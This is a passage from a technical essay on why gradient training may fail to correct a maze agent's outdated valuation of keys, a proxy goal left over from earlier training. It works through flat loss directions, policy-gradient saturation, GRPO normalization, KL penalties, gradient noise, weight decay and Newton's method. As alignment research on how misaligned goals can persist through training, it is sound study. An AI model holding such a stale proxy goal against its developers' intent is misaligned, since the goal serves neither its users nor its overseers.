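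It is less clear how such a valuation would arise. A weight that barely moves the valuation slows learning it as much as unlearning it, so the agent would need a long time to acquire the error or would have to start with it. When the environment changes, though, a valuation can form quickly while keys matter in every maze and then fade slowly once the mazes that would correct it are rare. So if a stale valuation persists in practice, I would guess that the cause is more often rare corrections or low stakes than insensitive weights.

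### Errors that never change a choice

The key collector adjusts its effort smoothly, so every error in $w$ changes what it does, but many choices are all or nothing. Suppose the agent can either skip a surplus key or make a detour for it that reduces its reward by 0.5. It makes the detour whenever $w$, the value it stores for the key, is above 0.5. If the key is truly worth 0.9, the detour is the correct choice, and the agent earns the same reward whether it values the key at 0.9, 1 or 50. The loss is flat for every $w$ above 0.5, so rewarded behaviour provides no gradient there.

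Training may fail to correct an agent even in a maze where it can pursue the proxy goal at the expense of the true goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call such mazes only "possibly" distinguishing, because an agent may happen to pursue the proxy in a way that also serves the true goal. Counting distinguishing mazes can therefore overstate how much correction an agent gets.

An error of this kind can still matter later. In a new maze where the detour carries a penalty of 0.95, an agent with $w = 1$ makes the detour and loses 0.05 each time. Even if training included this maze, an agent that chooses by a strict threshold would get no gradient at $w = 1$, since a slightly lower $w$ leads to the same detour. An agent that chooses partly at random does get a gradient, because a slightly lower $w$ makes the detour less likely, but this gradient also fades once a choice is nearly certain. An agent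 that also learns to predict its rewards can correct the valuation from its prediction errors, even if its choices stay the same.

### Flat directions that carry no valuation

Many flat directions have nothing to do with what an agent values. A rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common type of unit, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If we double all the weights leading into such a unit and halve those leading out, the network computes the same output for every input. Bushnaq and colleagues note that two of the weight matrices in a language model's attention layers affect the output only through their product, so these matrices can also change without affecting the output, as long as their product stays the same.

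Moving along these directions changes no valuation, so a stale valuation cannot persist in them. Training does not push along them either. *Directions That Don't Drift* (2026) gives a short proof that the gradient has no component along a symmetry of the loss at any point, not just near a minimum. In a small attention model, the measured component was $2.7 \times 10^{-16}$, which is zero up to rounding error, compared with 0.35 when random numbers replaced the gradient.

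A network can therefore have many flat directions without any stale valuations. Rescalings account for only some of these directions. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (Dong and Cheng, 2026) studies networks with one hidden layer. With $m$ hidden units and $d$ inputs, these have $m(d+1)$ parameters but only $m$ independent rescalings, so with a hundred inputs, rescalings make up less than 1% of the directions. Dong and Cheng also describe other weight changes that leave the output the same. If a unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can change freely, and if two units compute the same thing, one's contribution can be shifted to the other. Arjevani finds large clusters of near-zero curvature that neither the usual weight symmetries nor a shortage of training examples can explain, so some of those directions may carry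 valuations.

Moving the weights along a flat direction and comparing the network's outputs before and after shows what that direction does. Bushnaq and colleagues measure the average squared difference between the outputs, which they call a "behavioral loss", because two networks can have the same training loss and still compute different functions. If the outputs change in training mazes but the loss hardly does, the direction may carry a valuation that is rare or low-stakes. It may instead carry one whose errors never affected a choice if the outputs change only in mazes outside training. A pure rescaling doesn't change the outputs in any maze.

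### The parameterization objection

If we store the worth of a key in cents instead of dollars, so that $w = \theta/100$, the agent behaves exactly as before. But the sensitivity $g$ falls to 0.01, which makes the curvature ten thousand times smaller and raises the half-life from 693 steps to about 6.9 million. Whether a valuation is flat therefore depends on the choice of units, which seems odd.

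Dinh and colleagues raised this objection against a different claim, that networks at flat minima do better on new data. Their main example is the rescaling of ReLU networks. Multiplying the incoming weights by $c$ and dividing the outgoing weights by $c$ divides the curvature along the incoming weights by $c^2$ and multiplies the curvature along the outgoing weights by $c^2$. They prove that for any minimum with nonzero curvature, there is another with identical outputs whose largest curvature is arbitrarily high. Flatness therefore isn't determined by the function a network computes. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) supports their side with synthetic tasks in which both sharp and flat models generalize perfectly.

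The objection is much weaker when the question is how fast training corrects an error, because gradient descent itself depends on the units. Granziol notes that rescaling changes the gradient as well as the Hessian, and that nobody changes the parameterization during training. If the network stores the worth in cents, gradient descent takes ten thousand times as many steps to correct it. Dinh and colleagues conclude only that flatness means little until one specifies the parameterization, and *On the curvature of the loss landscape* (2023) likewise recommends measuring flatness relative to each model's own parameter space.

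*The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) makes this precise. Gradient descent depends on a metric, which is a rule for how long a step in each parameter is. Ordinary gradient descent treats a unit step in every parameter as equally long. If $G$ is the metric, the eigenvalues of $G^{-1}H$ at a minimum stay the same under any change of parameters, as long as $G$ is converted along with $H$. In the example, a step of one cent is a hundredth as long as a step of one dollar, so $G$ becomes 0.0001. This cancels the drop in curvature, and the half-life is 693 steps again. Ordinary training software does not convert $G$, so it treats a one-cent step as if it were as long as a one-dollar step.

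Even with the conversion, the agreement is exact only for infinitely small steps or for simple changes of units like this one. *Mirrorless Mirror Descent* (2020) shows that natural gradient descent generally depends on the parameterization when the steps have a finite size, although people often recommend it as independent of the parameterization.

The objection also applies to only one of the four sources of flatness. Changing the units of the weights alters $g$, but not how often surplus keys occur, how much reward is at stake, or how strongly the agent's effort responds to its valuation. We can compare two valuations on these three factors without looking inside the network.

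But we cannot work out a half-life that way. Suppose two agents each compute the worth of a surplus key as the product $ab$ of two weights, and both get 1. The first agent has $a = b = 1$, and the second has $a = 10$ and $b = 0.1$. They behave identically in every maze. The squared sensitivities add up to 2 in the first agent and to about 100 in the second. If one maze in a hundred has surplus keys and the learning rate is 0.1, the error has a half-life of about 350 steps in the first agent and about 7 in the second.

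## How the gradient depends on the kind of training

The half-lives so far assume that gradient descent acts directly on the reward an agent loses, and that the agent's effort varies smoothly with its valuation. Actual training procedures compute gradients from experience in different ways, so the same stale valuation can be corrected within a few steps under one procedure but remain at the end of the run under another.

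To compare the kinds of training, suppose every maze contains one worthless surplus key, and the detour to fetch it reduces the agent's reward by $c = 0.5$. The agent still values keys, so it makes the detour. The learning rate is 0.1.

### Predicting what a key is worth

Many agents learn to predict future reward and choose the action with the highest predicted reward. The usual way to train these predictions is temporal-difference learning. After each step, the agent adds the reward it just received to its estimate of future reward from the new situation, and moves its previous estimate towards that sum.

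If the agent predicts $w$ for a surplus key that truly leads to $v$, the average correction per step is $\eta\alpha(v-w)$, where $\alpha$ is again the share of mazes with surplus keys. The error signal is the deviation itself, so low stakes do not weaken it. (In the effort version of the key collector, stakes a tenth as high made the half-life ten times longer.)

If $w$ starts at 1 and $v = 0$, the prediction falls below 0.5 after seven steps. The agent then stops fetching the key because it no longer seems worth the detour. If only one maze in a hundred had surplus keys, this would take about 690 steps.

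Correction can take longer because the agent uses one estimate to correct another. If the later estimate is also out of date, the correction has to spread back from the end of the maze, where a leftover key earns nothing. The agent also learns only about situations it enters. An agent that overvalues keys seeks them out and so discovers its error, but one that undervalues keys walks past them and may never get the experience that would correct it.

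### Copying a demonstrator

In imitation learning, the agent learns to give high probability to what a demonstrator did. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a language model trains on examples of good answers, works this way. Let the agent make the detour with probability $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ measures its preference for the detour and $m = 0$ means even odds. If the demonstrator makes the detour with probability $q$, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to $m$ is

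$$\sigma(m) - q,$$

the gap between the agent's probability and the demonstrator's.

At $m = 10$, the agent makes the detour 99.995% of the time. If the demonstrator never makes it, the gradient is almost 1, the largest it can be. The preference falls by about 0.1 per step, and after about 110 steps the agent makes the detour half the time.

This gradient does not depend on $c$, the reward lost by choosing wrongly, either. A demonstrated choice has the same effect on the gradient whether the alternative would have lost half the reward or a millionth of it. But the demonstrator has to choose correctly. If a person picks up useless keys three times in ten because it hardly matters, the agent learns to do the same.

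### Trying actions and comparing their rewards

Policy-gradient training has no demonstrator. The agent tries actions, and the procedure makes those that earned more than usual more likely. The agent's average reward from the choice is $-c\,\sigma(m)$, and its slope is

$$\frac{d}{dm}\big[-c\,\sigma(m)\big] = -c\,\sigma(m)\,\big(1-\sigma(m)\big).$$

At $m = 10$ the factor $\sigma(1-\sigma)$ is about 0.000045, so the gradient that should correct the agent is almost zero even though the agent nearly always errs.

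| Preference $m$ | Chance of the detour | Size of imitation gradient | Size of policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.99995 | 0.000023 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.993 | 0.0033 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| −5 | 0.7% | 0.0067 | 0.0033 |

With small steps, training takes $(e^m + 2m - e^{-m})/(\eta c)$ steps to get from $m$ to even odds, or about 441,000 steps from $m = 10$. More than 60% of those steps lower $m$ from 10 to 9, which reduces the chance of the detour from 99.995% to 99.988%.

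Training is slow to correct the agent because the agent skips the key only about once in 22,000 tries. Until it skips the key, it has no better reward to compare with the one it keeps getting.

The same factor also slows down learning the habit. Suppose fetching a key used to raise the agent's reward by $b$ and now lowers it by $c$, and that policy-gradient training built up the preference from even odds over $T$ steps. Getting back to even odds then takes $T \cdot b/c$ steps. A habit that took 100,000 steps to build when a key gained the agent 0.5 takes a million steps to undo if a key now lowers the reward by 0.05. If only one maze in a hundred contains a surplus key, undoing the habit takes a hundred million steps.

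Many agents combine a predictor of reward with a separate policy that chooses actions. In such an agent, the prediction for a surplus key could become correct after a few steps while the policy keeps fetching keys, because the corrected prediction affects the policy only through a policy gradient.

### Saturation is not a second-order loss

A policy is saturated when it puts nearly all its probability on a few actions. Saturation weakens the gradient for a different reason than a second-order loss does. Near an optimum, the gradient is small because correcting the error would gain little reward. But at $m = 10$, the saturated agent loses almost all of the 0.5 it could lose, and the bound on how much reward a surviving error can lose does not apply. Under policy-gradient training, the habit might therefore last even if every surplus key set off an explosion. If the explosion made $c = 1$,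 the agent would still need about 220,000 steps to reach even odds.

As the agent recovers from saturation, the correction gets stronger because the agent tries the alternative more and more often, whereas in a quadratic valley the correction gets weaker as the error shrinks. The last stretch from $m = 5$ to even odds takes only about 3,200 of the 441,000 steps. The agent's reward would therefore appear flat for most of the run and then improve fairly suddenly.

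One cannot tell these two cases apart by measuring curvature. In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) prove for a simple class of models that, on any one prompt with a single right answer, the gradient and the curvature are both at most a constant times the variance of the reward. That variance is the same whether the model is right 99% of the time or wrong 99% of the time.

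Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2021), in *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies*, say a policy can become saturated on the wrong action because the environment changed, because it was trained earlier on a different task, or because of bad luck in noisy updates. They show why random variation in the rewards doesn't free the agent under the usual update. In an example with three actions whose average rewards are 0, 0 and 1, an agent always picks the first. The usual update multiplies the reward's noise by the difference between the action taken and the agent's probabilities, which is zero here, so the noise has no effect. If the update doesn't subtract the probabilities, the noise moves the preferences at random until the agent tries another action. In their experiments, which ranged from bandits (problems with a single repeated choice) to larger reinforcement learning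 tasks, policies trained with this changed update were much less likely to get stuck.

### Language models with nearly equal rewards

Language models seldom put nearly all their probability on one output, so saturation of this kind might seem irrelevant to them. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a more general result. For an input $x$,

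$$\|\nabla V(x)\| \le 6\,L\,\gamma \cdot \mathrm{std}(x)^{2/3}.$$

Here $V(x)$ is the model's average reward on the input $x$, $L$ is the length of the output in tokens (words or pieces of words), and $\gamma$ is the maximum sensitivity of the model's next-token scores to the model's parameters. The reward standard deviation, $\mathrm{std}(x)$, measures how much the reward varies across the outputs the model produces for $x$. The average reward does not appear on the right-hand side, so the gradient can vanish even when the model is doing very badly.

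An agent may know ten routes to the surplus key and take each a tenth of the time. Its choice of route is highly uncertain, but the gradient is zero if all ten routes earn the same reward and the agent never skips the key.

The bound can be very loose. In the yes-or-no case with $c = 1$ and $m = 10$, the standard deviation is 0.0067 and the bound (with $L = \gamma = 1$) is about 0.21, thousands of times the actual gradient. But the same paper compares learning times in a simplified linear model, and these agree with the worked case. Policy-gradient training takes at least on the order of $1/\mathrm{std}^2$, whereas supervised fine-tuning takes only on the order of $\ln(1/\mathrm{std})$.

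Razin and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice on GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using the small language models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three of the seven datasets contained many inputs with a low average reward and a reward standard deviation near zero. Two of these were NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, and ToTTo, which asks for a sentence describing a table. On both, reinforcement learning changed the reward mostly on inputs whose rewards had varied before training (correlations of 0.48 and 0.46). For supervised fine-tuning, the correlations were only 0.05 and 0.16.

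Another possible cause of these correlations is that a language model has so many possible outputs that it may never sample the good ones. The researchers therefore ran classification tasks with few enough labels to compute the average gradient exactly. They first trained each network to spread its probability over several labels for each example, then rewarded a single label, which for some examples was not among the earlier ones. On those examples, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time, while supervised fine-tuning quickly reached the maximum. I think this is their most relevant experiment because the network has to reverse something it learned in earlier training.

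These runs used Adam, an optimizer that rescales steps, but this did not fix the problem. Adam rescales the gradient of a whole batch of inputs, so an input with a tiny gradient still contributes almost nothing compared with the others. Raising the learning rate fails for the same reason. On NarrativeQA, learning rates 10 to 1,000 times the default lowered the final training reward from 0.101 to 0.053 or less.

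It rose to 0.537 when supervised fine-tuning came before the reinforcement learning. With only 40% of the usual fine-tuning steps and 1% of the labelled inputs, reinforcement learning still reached 96% of the reward it reached after full fine-tuning. The worked case shows why so little fine-tuning is enough. About 50 steps of imitation lower $m$ from 10 to 5, which reduces the policy-gradient steps needed to reach even odds from 441,000 to about 3,200.

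### Rewards that are correct but too close together

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the rewards come from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which outputs people prefer. Developers usually judge it by how often it ranks two outputs correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that even a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can make learning arbitrarily slow if it gives nearly equal rewards to the outputs the language model is likely to produce.

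The experiments used Pythia-2.8B, a larger language model than those of 2023. One reward model ranked all outputs correctly but gave them similar rewards, with a variance of 0.111. Five others made many ranking errors but had variances between 0.314 and 0.630. Training with the perfectly accurate model raised the true reward, as estimated by a separate, high-quality reward model, significantly more slowly than training with less accurate ones. After one pass through the data, the correlation between a reward model's variance and the gain in the reward used for training was 0.98, though over only a handful of reward models. A reward function may therefore correctly rank skipping the key above fetching it and still do little to correct an agent's stale valuation if the difference in reward is small.

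Training can also strengthen an outdated habit before correcting it. Suppose an agent goes straight to the chest 1% of the time, for a reward of 1; fetches a surplus key on the way 50% of the time, for a reward of 0.8; and wanders about 49% of the time, for a reward of −1. In the simplest policy-gradient model, an action's score grows at a rate proportional to its probability times its advantage over the average reward. The average here is −0.08, so the score for fetching the key grows about 40 times as fast as the score for going straight to the chest.

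Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove that attraction to a mediocre output can stall learning for an arbitrarily long time if the best output is unlikely enough at the start. This holds even with exact gradients, so rare sampling of the best output is not the only cause. Wrongly giving the mediocre output a low reward can then speed up learning. The proof covers a simple model in which changing one output's score does not change the others. If a network represents the mediocre and best outputs similarly, progress on one can help the other.

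Shang and colleagues found something similar when they trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to satisfy two constraints at once. When each constraint was worth half the reward, the model sometimes learned only the one it already met more often. In those cases, rewarding only answers that met both could teach both faster.

### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models to reason, samples a group of answers to each prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When the rewards differ only slightly, this division enlarges the differences, but that may not solve the problem of weak gradients.

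It does remove the effect of low stakes in the simplest case. For a group of $G$ answers, of which $k$ earn the higher of two possible rewards, Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that the update is

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\big(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-\big),$$

where $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average directions in parameter space that make the better and the worse answers more likely. They state this for rewards of 1 and 0, but the division cancels any other gap between two rewards as well. If one try in a group of eight skips the surplus key, the multiplier is 0.33, whether the detour costs 0.5 or 0.0005. Without the division it would be $0.11c$. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise finds that leaving out the division makes the signal nearly three times smaller for right-or-wrong rewards and groups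 of eight.

Group normalization enlarges differences within a group, but there are none to enlarge when all eight tries make the detour. The chance that some tries in a group make the detour and others don't is $1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$, where $p$ is the chance of the detour. At $m = 10$ this is about 0.04%, or one group in roughly 2,750. Group normalization helps with low stakes but does not fix saturation. The agent still needs about 83,000 steps on average, each with a group of eight tries, to bring the chance of the detour down to 50%.

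Groups without contrast are also common outside the worked case. Bay and Yearick used the rates at which the language model Llama-3.1-8B solved 215,608 mathematics problems to calculate that 44% of groups of eight answers would be all right or all wrong. For groups of 64, the figure would still be 17%. The model already solves many of these problems and needs no correction on them.

One remedy, DAPO, discards unanimous groups and samples more prompts to replace them. This avoids useless updates, but finding one contrast in the worked case would still take about 22,000 tries. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes another remedy, RL-ZVP, which constructs a signal from the model's uncertainty about each token when all rewards are equal. I doubt this would help a fully saturated agent much, because any signal attached to a detour is multiplied by the gradient of the detour's log-probability, which is $1-\sigma(m)$,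 or 0.000045 at $m = 10$.

Experiments are consistent with this. When Ge and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, dividing by the standard deviation made little difference at first, when many groups were unanimous. By step 300, the model trained with the division scored about 3 percentage points higher on easy problems and 7 points higher on hard ones. The division made no clear difference for a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training problems.

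Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the effect of low stakes completely only if the detour is the sole reason why rewards in a group differ. If the agent also finds more chests on some tries than on others, so that rewards vary with a standard deviation of 1, a detour that lowers the reward by 0.001 still contributes only about 0.001 after the division. The cancellation can also be undesirable. *Plan-R1* (2025), which concerns planning with several objectives, warns that the division can distort training when the size of a reward expresses its priority. In the mazes, a trivial detour in one group could affect the parameters as strongly as a fall into lava in another.

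### A penalty for leaving a reference model

When all rewards in a group are equal, a penalty that many developers subtract from the reward may still change the parameters. The penalty grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's output probabilities and those of a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. It helps preserve what the model learned earlier, including any outdated valuation.

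*ExTra* (2026) proves that when all of GRPO's sampled answers to a problem get equal rewards, the gradient comes only from this penalty, if the developer uses one. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) shows that the penalty dominated the updates in training on 190 mathematics problems, each of which a small model had got either right every time or wrong every time in 512 tries.

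Near an optimum, we can calculate how much of a stale valuation the penalty preserves. Let $\lambda$ be the curvature of the loss and $\rho$ the curvature of the penalty, including whatever coefficient the developer gives it. If the correct value is $w^*$ and the reference model holds the stale value $w_{\text{ref}}$, training minimizes

$$\tfrac12\lambda\,(w-w^*)^2 + \tfrac12\rho\,(w-w_{\text{ref}})^2.$$

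Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$w - w^* = \frac{\rho}{\lambda+\rho}\,(w_{\text{ref}}-w^*).$$

A share $\rho/(\lambda+\rho)$ of the stale deviation remains however long training lasts. If the two curvatures are equal, the agent ends up halfway between the correct value and the stale one. It approaches that point faster than it would have approached the correct value, because the half-life now depends on the sum $\lambda+\rho$.

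The rarity of surplus keys does not change this end point if the reward and the penalty act on the valuation in the same mazes. When a share $\alpha$ of mazes has surplus keys, both curvatures contain the factor $\alpha$, which cancels. Training takes a hundred times as long to reach the same compromise with $\alpha = 0.01$ as with $\alpha = 1$. If the penalty also covers mazes in which the valuation changes the agent's behaviour but not its reward, those mazes add only to $\rho$, and more of the stale valuation remains.

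More of a deviation survives training when the stakes are low, because lower stakes shrink the reward but not the penalty. With a penalty curvature of 0.1 and a loss curvature of 1, 9% of the deviation survives. If the stakes are a tenth as high, 50% survives, and if they are a hundredth as high, 91% survives.

The yes-or-no case has an exact solution that does not require being near an optimum. If $\beta$ is the penalty's coefficient, the slope of the reward minus the penalty is

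$$-\sigma(m)\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\,\big[c + \beta\,(m - m_{\text{ref}})\big],$$

which is zero at $m = m_{\text{ref}} - c/\beta$. The saturation factor multiplies both terms, so like rarity it affects only how long training takes. With $m_{\text{ref}} = 10$, $c = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the agent settles at $m = 5$ and makes the useless detour 99.3% of the time forever. With $\beta = 0.01$ it would settle at $m = -40$ and practically never make it.

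Group normalization changes this result because GRPO divides the reward, but not the penalty, by the group's standard deviation. With groups of eight and $\beta = 0.1$, the reward and penalty gradients balance at about $m = -16$ however much reward the detour loses, so the agent would eventually give up the detour even if it lost very little.

Some developers drop the KL penalty. Ge and colleagues cite recent work on tasks with automatically checkable answers in which doing so made training faster and gave better results. Without the penalty, $\rho$ and the share of a stale valuation that survives in the limit are both zero, so how much of it remains again depends on when training stops.

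## Gradient noise, weight decay and the choice of optimizer

The half-lives calculated for low curvature apply to plain gradient descent with an exact gradient. Real training estimates the gradient from a random batch of experience, often shrinks every weight a little at each step, and seldom uses plain gradient descent. Step 4 of the argument is that training is finite and noisy, but so far the argument has relied only on training being finite.

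### Noise around the right value

Take again the key collector that values surplus keys at 1 instead of 0.9, with a curvature of 0.01, a learning rate of 0.1 and a half-life of 693 steps. The corrective gradient starts at 0.001. Now add to each gradient a random number $\xi_t$ with mean zero and standard deviation $s = 0.1$, a hundred times the size of the correction. The deviation follows

$$d_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,d_t - \eta\,\xi_t.$$

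Averaged over many runs, the noise cancels and the deviation shrinks by the factor $1-\eta\lambda$ per step, exactly as before. Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, derive the same result for quadratic losses that vary from batch to batch. But a single run also accumulates noise. Each step multiplies the variance $V$ of the deviation by $(1-\eta\lambda)^2$ and adds $\eta^2s^2$, so the variance stops growing when

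$$V = (1-\eta\lambda)^2V + \eta^2s^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad V = \frac{\eta s^2}{\lambda(2-\eta\lambda)} \approx \frac{\eta s^2}{2\lambda}.$$

For the key collector this variance is 0.05, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.22, more than twice the stale error of 0.1. After only 90 steps, the accumulated noise is as large as the remaining error. After a few thousand steps, the valuation no longer depends on the old one, but it is still not correct. An agent that used to overvalue surplus keys by 0.1 may now undervalue them by 0.3.

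The reward lost this way is small. The average excess loss is $\tfrac12\lambda V$, which is about $\eta s^2/4$ because the curvature $\lambda$ cancels. *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this result to estimate how many directions of a real network are steep. If every direction that has had time to settle adds the same amount, the final loss should rise in proportion to the final learning rate, and the slope gives the number of such directions. In GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, the slope implied about 5 million such directions, or 4% of the total. The estimate depends on the paper's simplified loss landscape, but it suggests that most directions are flat.

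Lowering the learning rate reduces the spread but slows the correction. At a tenth of the rate, the spread is 0.07 and the half-life is 6,930 steps. A warmup-stable-decay schedule lowers the rate only near the end of a run. Liu and colleagues derive the schedule that shrinks the spread fastest in a direction of known curvature. By their formula, that schedule still needs 6,000 steps to halve the key collector's spread, while the final phase in their GPT-2 runs lasted 1,000 steps. Larger batches also reduce the spread, and they don't slow the correction. A batch a hundred times larger has a tenth of the noise.

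### Does the noise shrink with the curvature?

The calculation treated $s$ as fixed. But if only one maze in a hundred contains surplus keys, the other ninety-nine may add no noise to the value placed on those keys, just as they add no correction. Nine in ten surplus keys open a chest, so each is worth either 1 or 0, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If this is the only source of noise and each step uses one maze, the gradient's noise variance is $0.09\alpha$ near the optimum. The curvature is $\alpha$, so $\alpha$ cancels in the formula for $V$, and the long-run spread is about 0.07 whether surplus keys occur in every maze or in one in ten thousand.

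*When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) proves a similar relation for its model of training, in which the noise variance in any direction is proportional to the curvature there, up to constants. If the noise variance is $s^2 = \gamma\lambda$, the long-run variance is $\eta\gamma/2$ in every direction.

But flat directions take a long time to reach that spread. The table shows a stale error of 0.1 after 100,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, with noise of 0.1 where the curvature is 0.01.

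| Curvature | Average error left | Spread if noise is fixed | Spread if noise variance is proportional to curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | practically none | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.0001 | 0.037 | 2.1 | 0.21 |
| 0.000001 | 0.099 | 3.1 | 0.03 |

Whether an old valuation survives in the flattest direction depends on which kind of gradient noise real training has. Noise of a fixed size would change the valuation beyond recognition, or move it so far that the loss is no longer flat. Noise that shrinks as curvature decreases would leave it almost intact.

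*How neural networks find generalizable solutions* (2020) reported the first measurements, in which network weights fluctuated less in flatter directions. This was surprising because particles in a physical system at equilibrium wander farthest where the energy landscape is flattest. Yu Feng and Yuhai Tu, who published the finding in 2021, defined flatness as the width over which the loss stays below about 2.7 times its minimum. *Stochastic Gradient Descent and Anomaly of Variance-flatness Relation in Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) restates their result as a variance roughly inversely proportional to the fourth power of this width. In a quadratic valley with curvature $\lambda$, the width is proportional to $1/\sqrt\lambda$, so the variance would grow as $\lambda^2$.

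*Anti-Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) reports that other researchers had predicted and measured an equal spread of the weights in all directions. It points out that when training uses every example exactly once per pass, as is usual, the noise at fixed parameters sums to zero over the pass, so later batches partly undo the random movement from earlier ones. This reduces wandering most in slow, flat directions. An agent that keeps gathering new experience gets no such cancellation. The amount of data may matter too, since *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks* (2023) finds that even a single-layer linear network has unequal fluctuations unless there are very many examples.

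Measurements from 2026 support the idea that gradient noise is smaller in directions with less curvature. Ignashin and colleagues started 50 independent runs from the same point in a language model with 6.6 million parameters and tracked the variance across runs along the 20 steepest directions. It levelled off at about the same value in all 20 directions, and that value was proportional to the learning rate. In a smaller model, where they could compute the whole Hessian, the variance in nearly flat directions was still growing when the runs ended.

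In *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026) compared noise and curvature directly in small image classifiers. Within a single layer, the noise variance scaled as a power of the curvature, with an exponent close to 1 for squared error and up to about 1.4 for cross-entropy. They attribute this to the noise depending on the average of the *squared* curvatures of single examples, while the Hessian is the average of the curvatures themselves.

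The key collector example shows why the exponent can vary between 1 and 2, the limits that Zhang and colleagues prove. If surplus keys are ten times rarer, the noise variance and the curvature both fall tenfold, so the exponent is 1. If the stakes are ten times lower instead, every gradient shrinks tenfold. The curvature then also falls tenfold, but the noise variance falls a hundredfold, so the exponent is 2.

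Noise is therefore less likely to erase stale valuations in flat directions than the fixed-noise calculation implies. But the evidence is weakest for the flattest directions, which matter most here. Zhang and colleagues left them out because measurements there are numerically unstable. In the theory of Ignashin and colleagues, a small amount of noise remains even at zero curvature, and over a long enough run it could still move a valuation a long way.

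### Weight decay pulls towards zero

Weight decay multiplies every weight by $1-\eta\delta$ at each step, whatever the reward, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\delta$ is the decay coefficient. For a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, each step removes 0.003% of a weight, so the weight halves in about 23,000 steps even where the loss is exactly flat. After 100,000 steps, 5% of the weight is left with a constant learning rate and 22% with a cosine schedule.

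This looks like a remedy for stale valuations. It would be one if surplus keys were worthless and the network stored their value in a weight of its own, because zero would then be the right setting. When the right value is $w^*$, the correction and the decay balance at

$$w = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\delta}\,w^*,$$

which is the earlier formula for a KL penalty with zero in place of the reference model. If surplus keys are worth 0.9, the curvature is 0.01 and the decay is 0.1, plain gradient descent ends at 0.08. The agent used to overvalue surplus keys by 0.1 and now undervalues them by 0.82.

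Weight decay can also keep an outdated value from being fully corrected. Suppose the network again adds up two numbers, $q$ for every key and $c$ for surplus keys only. If ordinary keys are worth 1 and surplus keys are worth 0, the right value of $c$ is $-1$. Decay pulls $c$ towards zero, which pushes the agent back towards treating every key as good. With surplus keys in one maze in a hundred and a decay of 0.01, the agent ends up valuing a surplus key at 0.49, however long it trains. With a decay of 0.1, it values the key at 0.82.

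A network that learns a general rule before its exceptions may well store the exceptions as adjustments to the rule. If so, weight decay most weakens the adjustments for the rarest exceptions.

The effect of decay also depends on where the weight is in the network. Many networks rescale their internal signals to a standard size, so shrinking all the weights just before the rescaling doesn't change the output. Decay is also slower at lower learning rates. At a rate of 0.000001, a decay of 0.1 takes 6.9 million steps to halve a weight, so it would hardly change any valuation in such a run.

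### Dividing by the curvature

Newton's method divides the gradient along each eigenvector by the curvature there. Near a minimum this gives

$$d_{t+1} = d_t - \eta\,\frac{\lambda d_t}{\lambda} = (1-\eta)\,d_t.$$

The rate at which an error shrinks no longer depends on its curvature, provided the curvature is positive. Every such error has a half-life of under 7 steps with a learning rate of 0.1, and a single step removes them all with a learning rate of 1.

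Natural gradient descent instead divides the gradient by the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the parameters affect the model's output probabilities. This has the same effect as dividing by the Hessian where the two are equal. Zhang and colleagues point out that for a classifier with fixed labels, the usual argument for that equality requires infinitely large weights, so in practice natural gradient descent removes the dependence on curvature only approximately.

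Newton's method is impractical for large networks because the Hessian is too large. It also moves towards saddle points as readily as towards minima, since dividing by a negative curvature reverses the step. Practical versions usually add a constant to every curvature before dividing, which keeps the steps from becoming enormous in flat directions. If the constant is 0.01, an error in a direction with curvature 0.0001 shrinks at about 1% of the ideal speed.

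Noise sets a more basic limit, because dividing the gradient by 0.01 also multiplies its noise by a hundred. In the first example, with $s = 0.1$, Newton's method at a learning rate of 0.1 would halve the stale error in 7 steps but leave a spread of about 2.3. Bringing the spread back down to 0.22 requires a learning rate of 0.001, which makes the half-life 693 steps, the same as for gradient descent. In a single direction, Newton's method is only gradient descent with a different learning rate, so its advantage comes from giving each direction its own rate.

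The data limit how much any optimizer can learn. A surplus key's worth varies with a standard deviation of 0.3, so estimating its average to within 0.02 takes about 225 surplus keys, or 22,500 mazes if one maze in a hundred contains a surplus key.

### What Adam does to a weak gradient

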